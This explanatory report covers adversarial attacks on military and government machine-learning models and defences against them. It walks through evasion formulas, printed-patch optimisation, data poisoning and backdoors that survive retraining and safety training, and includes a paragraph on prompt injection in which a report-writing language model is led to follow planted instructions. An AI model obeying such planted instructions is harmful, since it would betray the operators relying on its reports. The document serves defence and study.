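# Defending military and government machine learning models against adversarial attacks

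## What are adversarial attacks on machine learning, and what is different in government use?

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, or to extract secrets from it, by exploiting the way it learned from data. Breaking into the computer that runs the model is a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, but an adversarial attack can work without a break-in. For example, a printed pattern on the roof of a truck may be enough to make a detector miss the truck. Armed forces and government agencies use models on aerial images, identity checks and documents, and in each case someone would benefit from a wrong answer.

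*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Three goals apply to any model. An availability attack makes the system slow or useless, an integrity attack makes it produce the answer the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, getting round the owner's restrictions on use. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

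Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work on spam filters in 2004. They date the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Interest grew sharply in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to a picture could make an image classifier give an answer the researchers chose. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for such pictures. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year. The first backdoor in an image classifier followed in 2017.

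### From examples to predictions

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For an object detector, the input is an image, stored as a grid of brightness values, and the output is a set of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. The weights start out more or less random. During training, software runs an image through the calculation, compares the output with a human labeller's answer, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. It then calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss (the full set of these slopes is the gradient) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, engineers freeze the weights and run the model on new images, a step called inference.

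The model recognizes a truck by whatever regularities in the training images lowered the loss, including some that no human would notice. No one writes down what a truck looks like, and engineers cannot simply read the weights to find out which regularities the model uses.

### One drone's detector, from collection to retraining

An army that wants to detect military vehicles from a small drone must first collect images, and its own archive probably has few. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes building such systems without open datasets or pretrained models as extremely slow and sometimes impossible. But using open data exposes the model to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. Attackers can do this cheaply when a large dataset is published as a list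 of web addresses, because they can buy some of the domains on the list and put different pictures there. Testers will usually notice poisoning meant to ruin the model's accuracy across the board, but they may well miss poisoning aimed at a handful of chosen inputs.

Next, people draw boxes around the objects in the pictures and label them. An attacker with influence over this work, perhaps through a contractor, can label tanks as lorries. An attacker without that influence has to leave the labels correct and alter only the pictures, which is called a clean-label attack. This typically needs more poisoned samples to plant a backdoor than an attack that also changes the labels.

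A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns during training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests on images that lack the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, such as a small patterned square, to some of the training images and gives them a false label, and the model learns to link the two. Liezenga and colleagues tested a patch-based backdoor because an opponent could fix the trigger to a tank in the field. On a small set of vehicle images that they had collected and labelled themselves, the attack worked only after they had poisoned a substantial portion of the data. They question how practical that would be, though results from one small dataset are not conclusive. An attacker can also introduce a backdoor by altering the training code or supplying a pretrained model that already contains one.

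The finished weights are then stored in a file, first on a server and later on the drone. Someone who can write to that file can change the model directly, which NIST's taxonomy classifies as model poisoning, while read access is enough to copy the whole model.

An attacker can target the detector in flight through evasion, which means altering an input, or the scene a sensor sees, so that the trained model gets it wrong. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern placed in the scene for this purpose. Detectors can be attacked in more ways than plain image classifiers because they have to locate objects as well as label them. An attack may cause a wrong label, a misplaced box, many false boxes, or no box at all.

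An attacker who can send the model inputs and read its answers can also mount other attacks. Model extraction copies the model's behaviour by querying it many times. Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training data. Data reconstruction tries to recover training data, while property inference tries to infer general facts about the data, such as the share of examples with some sensitive attribute. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make the computation slow and power-hungry, which would shorten a small drone's flight time.

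Software around the detector may be vulnerable to prompt injection, although the detector itself cannot follow instructions. If a language model turns detections, documents and camera frames into a written report, an attacker can plant instructions in text or images that the model reads, so that the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only has access to material that the system will later take in, such as a web page or, for a model that reads images, a painted sign. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

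Poisoning becomes possible again when, after some months, the army retrains the detector on footage from the field. An opponent who guesses that footage from today's flights will be used to train the next version can stage scenes for the camera. The three real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy (a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service) all exploited models that kept learning after release.

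### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Evasion holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In one demonstration, the model labeled every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels by any amount, but only inside a small area.

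*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a very simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "vehicle" and a negative total meaning "no vehicle". In this example, the image has 10,000 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the clean image scores +1.5. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02 (assuming none is already at the end of its range). Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score falls to −0.5, so the model's answer changes to "no vehicle". A change of 0.02 is about five steps on the 255-step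 brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

In general, the shift in the score is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For weights of a given size, an attacker can therefore shift the score further on a larger image. Random noise does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If the attacker in the example had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, the score would typically have moved by about 0.02 instead of 2.

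Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights. They computed how the loss changes with each pixel, kept only the sign, and moved every pixel by ε in that direction. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient computation. On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

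They took results like this as evidence that networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. But tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images lie across many linear regions of a network, while this explanation assumes a single region around each input. The arithmetic about small changes adding up still holds, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

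### What the attacker can see, and why attacks transfer

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its gradients exactly. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, though NIST's fuller definition also includes knowledge of the architecture, the training data and the training settings. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to test every new defence against adaptive attacks, because researchers have a history of publishing defences that withstand weak attacks but fail against stronger ones.

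Black-box access means that the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attacker can still search for a change to the input that fools the model by watching how the confidence scores, or even just the final labels, vary from query to query. Recent techniques typically find one in fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box access is anything between black-box and white-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

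An attacker who cannot query the target can still train a substitute model, build a white-box attack against it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the target. This relies on transferability, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines as the ability of an adversarial example made for one model to deceive a different one. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped adversarial examples among six small digit classifiers, error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. They also found that examples transferred between networks trained on separate sets of images.

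The experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) suggest why an attack built against one model can also work on another. Images contain patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can flip, and models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same ones. Two armies that train detectors on pictures of the same tanks would then share weaknesses even if they had never exchanged data or models. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), attacks transfer less well between networks trained with strong adversarial examples, and even less well when those networks are larger.

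### What changes in government use

The first difference in government use is the attacker. Defenders of a military system need to plan for a well-resourced attacker such as a state, which can hire specialists, train full-scale substitute models and practise attacks on them for months. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around the usual protections against extraction, such as limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones.

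Military hardware also falls into enemy hands. A company that hosts its model in its own data centre can keep the weights out of attackers' reach, so testing against white-box access is pessimistic. A military drone carries its weights over hostile territory. If it comes down, whoever finds it may be able to read them, and every identical drone has the same weaknesses. Encrypting the weights should help, but someone who has the hardware can try other methods. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them. It seems prudent to assume that attackers will have white-box access to any model that leaves the base.

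Using several sensors at once may help the defender. A pattern that fools a camera may not fool a radar, so an attacker has to fool both. How much this helps is still an open question. Some studies in NIST's review found that models with several kinds of input resisted attack better, while others succeeded in attacking all the inputs at once. Much of this research combines images with text, however, which makes it a poor guide to systems that use radar and infrared. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the US defence research agency's announcement of its GARD programme on robust models, put image-based models first and left multi-sensor systems for later.

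Classified data is harder for an outsider to poison or imitate, but it is also harder to check, since few people hold the clearance to label it and outside researchers cannot test on it. Liezenga and colleagues had to build their own dataset, and they consider large, representative military datasets necessary for assessing the poisoning risk further. Secrecy also makes privacy attacks more serious. An opponent could learn what a government had photographed just by confirming that a certain satellite picture was in the training set.

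Many sensitive systems run on networks with no outside connection. Outsiders cannot query these systems, which rules out a large family of black-box attacks but leaves transfer attacks and attacks through the physical scene. The TNO researchers similarly concentrate on patches because they consider it unrealistic that an opponent could add digital noise to images inside a well-protected military system. However, a unit on an isolated network may keep using a model with a known weakness for months, while the operator of an online service can watch its logs and replace a faulty model quickly.

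Buying models from outside suppliers undoes part of that isolation, because a model can already contain a backdoor when it is delivered. Researchers have built backdoors into pretrained models that remained after the buyer's further training, and others that remained after additional safety training. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. The US intelligence community's TrojAI programme has funded work on finding backdoors in finished models.

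Public records of incidents are scarce. The clearest government case in NIST's taxonomy is civilian. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified faces for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The aim was to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. None of the real-world attacks that the taxonomy describes involved a military system. Armed forces have obvious reasons to keep such incidents secret, and they may not always recognise them, because a detector's log looks much the same whether it missed a truck because of an attack or through ordinary error. Nobody can estimate from public sources how often military models are attacked, so the argument for defending them has to rest on experiments and on what an opponent could plausibly do.

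## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial attacks matter to armed forces in the field. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center named the military among the five areas that such attacks most immediately affect. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

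Part of the disagreement comes from mixing three grades of evidence. A laboratory result shows that an attack works when the researcher controls the input, usually by editing image files. A field trial tests the attack by putting a real object in front of a real sensor outdoors. Use by an opponent means that a hostile party has tried the attack on a system in service. Researchers have published thousands of laboratory papers, but field trials on aerial detectors are scarce, and the best-known possible example of use against a military system is doubtful.

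### DARPA's objection to the laboratory evidence

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which announces a programme to attack US military AI systems under realistic conditions, questions two assumptions behind most demonstrations. The first is that the attacker has access to the model. Researchers typically start with the model's weights and don't explain how an opponent would get them. The second is that the attacker has "pristine control" of the input. A researcher can edit a single image exactly as planned, but in the field the light, weather, glare, distance and viewing angle vary as the sensor and the target move.

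DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound, and says it is an open question whether attacks reach it in practice. On its *SABER* programme page, DARPA adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". This does not mean that the risks are low. The bound could also rise if someone finds better attacks than those researchers have tried so far.

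The point about access seems the weaker of the two. An opponent who recovers a crashed drone may get the model's weights with it, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that an attacker can do a lot of damage without them. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of everyday objects, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. The classifier got 73% of clean pictures right. An attacker with the weights cut that to 8%, and one who had neither the weights nor the training data and guessed the architecture wrongly cut it to 18%.

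The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker, who could change every pixel and trained the substitute model on very similar pictures. Blurring those pictures to imitate an opponent with a different sensor made little difference (20% instead of 18%), though real military data would probably differ by more than a blur. Still, the main reason to doubt that the attack would work in the field must be the difficulty of getting it through a real sensor, which the outdoor trials test.

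### Printed patches seen from the air

Early studies of patches against aerial models, in 2018 and 2020, pasted the patches into images digitally. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed theirs. Their target was YOLOv3, a widely used detector, which they had retrained to find cars from above. To design a patch, they pasted a random pattern onto the cars in their training photographs, varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast at random, and ran the detector. They then adjusted the pattern P, over and over, to

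minimise max S(P) + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P).

S(P) is the set of objectness scores, each of which is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a given box contains an object. The attacker wants to lower the highest score. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The researchers tested two patch designs on three cars. One was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet on the roof, and the other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. On the street, the roof patches reduced the average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, in sun and in shade, with the car parked or moving. The strips reduced it to 43% for a grey car and 75% for a white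 one. In the car park, roof patches reduced it to 21% for a blue car in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% for grey and white cars in the sun.

So printed patches can work outdoors, at least on these cars, but the attacker had a lot of help in this trial. Du and colleagues had the detector's weights. They had also photographed the same street and car park from the same heights beforehand and tuned the patches on those pictures, whereas an opponent will rarely know where a drone is going to fly. A patch can also lower a car's score without hiding it from the detector. If a car normally scores 0.9 and loses a quarter of that, it still scores about 0.68, above the researchers' usual detection threshold of 0.5.

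Another problem is that covering part of a car with anything makes it harder to recognise. In Du and colleagues' digital tests in the car park, patches of random colours lowered scores by 51%, compared with 88% for the optimised ones. They didn't print random patches for the outdoor trial, so it's unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from the adversarial pattern rather than the paper itself.

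Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests on the same kind of detector. Mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and placing the boxes correctly, was 56% on clean images, 20% with random roof patches and 6% with optimised ones. The strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch did in their digital tests, but the roof patch did better outdoors. Woo and Lee ran no new outdoor trial and took those figures from the earlier study by Du and colleagues. They suggest that small errors in placement spoil a pattern on the ground, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

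Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, ran a new experiment with more careful controls. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which ones their printer could produce, and let the optimiser use only those. They also compared every attack with a control decal of the same size. In simulation, none of the four detectors did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the adversarial decal than with the control. Models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes were sometimes more vulnerable.

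Shrestha and colleagues printed the decals and tested them physically, but detected no effect. The test put an upper limit of 13.3% on the attack's success rate, which is above the 12.1% predicted in simulation. The attack might therefore fail completely or work as well as it did in simulation, and a larger trial could show which.

RAND's trial came closer to a military setting. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with thick foliage and open desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had the weights of all three detectors they attacked, one of which was trained on drone footage of Humvees.

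Digital versions of the patches reduced detection almost to zero on all three models, but the printed versions were much less effective. At around 100 feet, they could make a detector split the Jeep into two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the patches stopped working. The detectors were poorly suited to the task even without an attack (none had a "Jeep" category, and one often classified the Jeep as a building). The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of distance than about exact success rates.

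With the same camera, doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across a patch. If each pixel covers g metres of ground, a patch s metres wide is s/g pixels across. Shrestha and colleagues used a 2-metre patch and 5.6 centimetres per pixel, which gives about 36 pixels. They had designed the pattern as a grid 256 points across, so about seven points in each direction merge into every pixel, and the finest detail disappears.

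Zhang and colleagues concluded that an opponent might need patches the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft, which would limit the method to fixed or semi-permanent sites. But a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers in the image, and a longer lens increases that number. A camera that zooms in far enough to show a vehicle clearly will also show whatever is on its roof. This may be one reason the Australian patches still worked at 60 metres while RAND's failed above 30. The football-field estimate probably applies better to cameras that survey a wide area than to one that has zoomed in on a suspect vehicle.

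They also argued that video helps the defender. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they think is enough to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

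### Would an opponent choose this method?

An opponent who wants to hide something can also use older and simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues compared such methods with adversarial attacks for radar and radio interception, imagining an opponent who wants to hide a valuable asset from both of these and from cameras at the same time.

For radar, researchers tested corner reflectors, metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. They added simulated one-foot-wide reflectors to images of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but did not change when they were scattered at random. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back to 56%. The researchers judged the tactic a poor one because bright spots also attract the attention of human analysts.

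For intercepted speech they tested a model that identifies speakers, using recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise, barely audible | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by 10% significantly hurt the model, and listeners could not hear the difference. An opponent could do this without knowing anything about the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack because it was built to fool software that transcribes speech. The adversarial attack was also much harder to spot afterwards than the cruder methods. Zhang and colleagues noted that attacks on speech models were improving quickly. A newer attack needed no access to the weights and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, though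 these took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

The study's comparison covers only attempts to hide things, which limits its conclusion. It excludes decoys, which might be an easier use of adversarial patterns, since an opponent could flood analysts with false alarms. It also excludes attacks that an intruder delivers through a computer network, on the grounds that someone with that access can do worse things.

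Others think that hacking is the more likely threat. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system as often more practical than mathematical attacks, if the attacker can get into the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cybersecurity the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks. An attacker can also combine the two methods. An intruder who can alter the camera feed has the clean control of the input that DARPA found missing in the field, which makes laboratory results a much better guide to what the attack can do. Such an intruder may prefer a subtle change to an obvious one, because engineers would soon repair a detector that had crashed but may not notice that it misses one type of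 vehicle. DARPA allows SABER's attackers to combine the methods in this way.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, goes further than the RAND researchers and writes that military AI "does not generate new vulnerabilities in kind". That seems right about hacking, jamming and camouflage, but it is harder to accept for a pattern that hides a truck from the model while any human observer can still see it.

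### Tyres on Russian bombers

The example people most often cite as real military use is Russia's practice of covering bombers with tyres. In August 2023, a commercial satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across its wings and fuselage, and pictures of other aircraft covered in tyres followed. The defence news site The War Zone suggested in *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that match targets against stored images, but said that nobody knew how well this worked.

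A year later, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in Washington that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported this as official confirmation of its theory, but her quoted remarks support less than that. She gave an unclassified example of an effect on computer vision models in general, and did not mention a particular missile, a test or an attack that had failed because of the tyres.

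Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Business Insider reported that some observers thought they were physical shields. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* relayed the view that they were meant to change the aircraft's heat signature, since the Storm Shadow missiles that Ukraine uses have thermal seekers. Satellite pictures confirm that the tyres were there, but their purpose is an inference, though a reasonable one, and no public evidence shows that they ever saved an aircraft.

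It is also doubtful whether putting tyres on planes counts as an adversarial attack. As far as anyone knows, nobody calculated the arrangement of the tyres from a model's gradients. They are camouflage, and they may work on a model because its training pictures contained no planes with tyres on them. An older missile that compares the scene with a stored picture may not use machine learning.

Moore was concerned about how long retraining takes. If an army needs six months to retrain its model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the opponent can put something else there the next day. An opponent can exploit this weakness in fielded models without knowing anything about machine learning.

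### Why public cases may be missing

Unless the tyres count, there is no well-documented public case of an opponent using a calculated attack against a military model. Sceptics can take this as a sign that such attacks are impractical. The usual reply is that secrecy and poor detection could also explain the lack of public cases.

The RAND researchers point out that an attack designed to hide an object is also designed to go unnoticed, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. They estimate that the time needed to discover one varies widely, depending on luck and on how often people check the model's output by hand. Once defenders have found the attack, they could send out a software fix within hours. Information about weaknesses in AI systems is hard to share even outside the military. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop about AI vulnerabilities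 where the barriers to sharing such information accurately were one of the main topics.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. An opponent who painted a pattern the size of a football field would have trouble hiding it from commercial satellites, which photographed the tyres within weeks or months at most. Since nobody has reported seeing such a pattern, there is modest evidence that nobody is doing this on a large scale. Outsiders would see little or nothing of poisoned data or a patch on the roof of one truck, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence against those attacks, though secrecy is not evidence that they are happening.

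*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND's European arm for the British foreign ministry, examines how successful attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It assumes that the consequences will grow as governments rely more on AI in their decisions. Even rare attacks could matter, because governments could mistake ordinary failures for attacks. In a crisis, for example, a government whose surveillance model missed a troop movement through ordinary error could blame an opponent who had done nothing to the model.

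## How can a model withstand manipulated images and sensor data?

Engineers can make evasion harder by training the model on attacked images, by taking a majority vote of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input, by covering parts of the image in turn, or by comparing one sensor with another. They can also filter the input before it reaches the model, which takes little computation, but attackers have defeated many such filters. Each method suits a particular kind of change, so a defence that works against faint changes to every pixel may do nothing against a patch on a truck's roof.

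### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the model while it is still learning and teaching it the right answers to the attacked images. Engineers look for the weights θ that

minimise the average, over all training images, of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The part in brackets is the attacker's evasion problem, and the minimisation around it is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did the following with each batch of images:

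1. Add a small random change to each image.
2. Move every pixel by 2/255 with the fast gradient sign method.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε = 8/255 from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each image has had ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, while also keeping the answers on clean images accurate.

The ten moves make a training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs as fast as any other model of its size, so the method adds nothing to the computing load on a drone. More training can also make the model less accurate under attack. In one run in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this accuracy peaked soon after the hundredth pass through the data and then fell, so engineers need to keep testing the model and save the best version.

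RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model gets 94.8% of clean pictures right and 0% of attacked ones. The model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that made adversarial training popular, gets 44% of attacked pictures right. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues gets 73.7% of attacked pictures and 93.7% of clean ones right.

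That 2024 result still seems to be the record. In April 2026 the newest entries on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in this test. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 categories instead of ten, the best figure on RobustBench is only 42.7%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

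Bartoldson and colleagues also trained models of many sizes to estimate how much more computing power would help. They predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. In a small test, people also correctly labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the gap between the models and perfect accuracy therefore comes from flaws in the test.

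These records depend on data that armed forces may not have. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images. An army would need an image generator that could produce convincing images of military vehicles in similar numbers, and it may have few real images to train the generator on.

The defence also makes models less accurate when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, but many of those comparisons used a related architecture because no exact match was available. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) claims that models that combine images and language lose little or no clean accuracy when adversarially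 trained on web-scale data. If so, the loss may depend partly on scale, which doesn't help a programme with a few thousand images.

The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study classified 46.7% of attacked images correctly on average. If an ordinary model fails on every attacked image, a rough calculation shows that the 8.5-point loss of accuracy on clean images is worth accepting only when more than about 15% of images are attacked (8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 46.7)). Few military systems will face attacks that often. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and an opponent will choose to hide the vehicles that matter most, so the defence may be justified at a much lower rate of attack.

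Protection also fades as the changes get larger. For the largest model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), accuracy fell from 72% on clean images to 55% under the smallest of five limits on the attacker's changes and 7% under the largest. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard under several definitions of a small change and found failures that the usual single definition misses. A patch falls further outside that definition because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Engineers can train on images with patches instead, but the model will then mainly resist patches like the ones they anticipated.

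A model that resists attacks does not necessarily categorize images as people do, so a picture that fools it may not look odd to a human analyst. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet models that classify 42% to 62% of attacked images correctly. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched the human choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two models matches whichever label a person picks. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

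### Randomised smoothing

A score of 73.7% means the attacks tried so far failed on 73.7% of the pictures, and a better attack could lower the score. Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, so its guarantee holds against every attack up to a stated size, including attacks by someone who has the model's weights.

The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each pixel value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and outputs the label with the most votes. Engineers first train the model on noisy images so that it can cope. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the winner, where

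R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the winning label's share of the vote and pB is the runner-up's. In practice, the software estimates both shares from a sample and uses cautious bounds for them. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle.

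The proof depends on how much the cloud of noisy copies of the original image overlaps with the cloud of noisy copies of the altered image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d, but the two clouds still mostly overlap when d is small compared with σ. At worst, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These shares are equal when d = R.

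With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On the same scale, the size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. If it shifts each of them by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, its size is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is far more than the guarantee covers. Covering it with the same vote shares would take noise with σ of about 34, which would completely hide the picture.

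A larger majority among the noisy copies extends the guarantee only a little. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image for their certificates, which is far too many for live video. Even if all of them get the same label, the guarantee with σ = 0.5 covers changes only up to a size of about 1.9. On ImageNet, they could certify the correct answer for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, moves each value by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

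Smoothing might be useful against an intruder who makes faint changes to an image file to avoid notice, but it is unsuitable against anything an opponent can print and put on a vehicle.

### Masking patches

An adversarial patch stops working when something covers it. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses this to give a guarantee for images that contain one patch. The defender chooses the largest patch size to guard against and prepares a set of masks, typically 36, so that at least one will completely cover a patch of that size anywhere in the image. The software classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.

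If the answers differ, the software keeps each mask that gave a minority answer in place and adds every mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the software outputs it. If none does, it outputs the majority answer.

To certify an image, engineers check that the model labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one of the first masks will cover it, and the model will give the correct answer for that masked image. If that answer is in the minority, it will stay the same under every second mask, because the engineers have already checked those pairs. A wrong minority answer will change when one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The output is therefore correct wherever the patch is and whatever is printed on it.

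On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and could certify 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. This guarantee is much more useful against physical attacks than the one smoothing gives, but it holds only if the defender guesses the maximum patch size correctly and the model can recognise the object with parts of the picture missing. The standard proof also allows only one patch.

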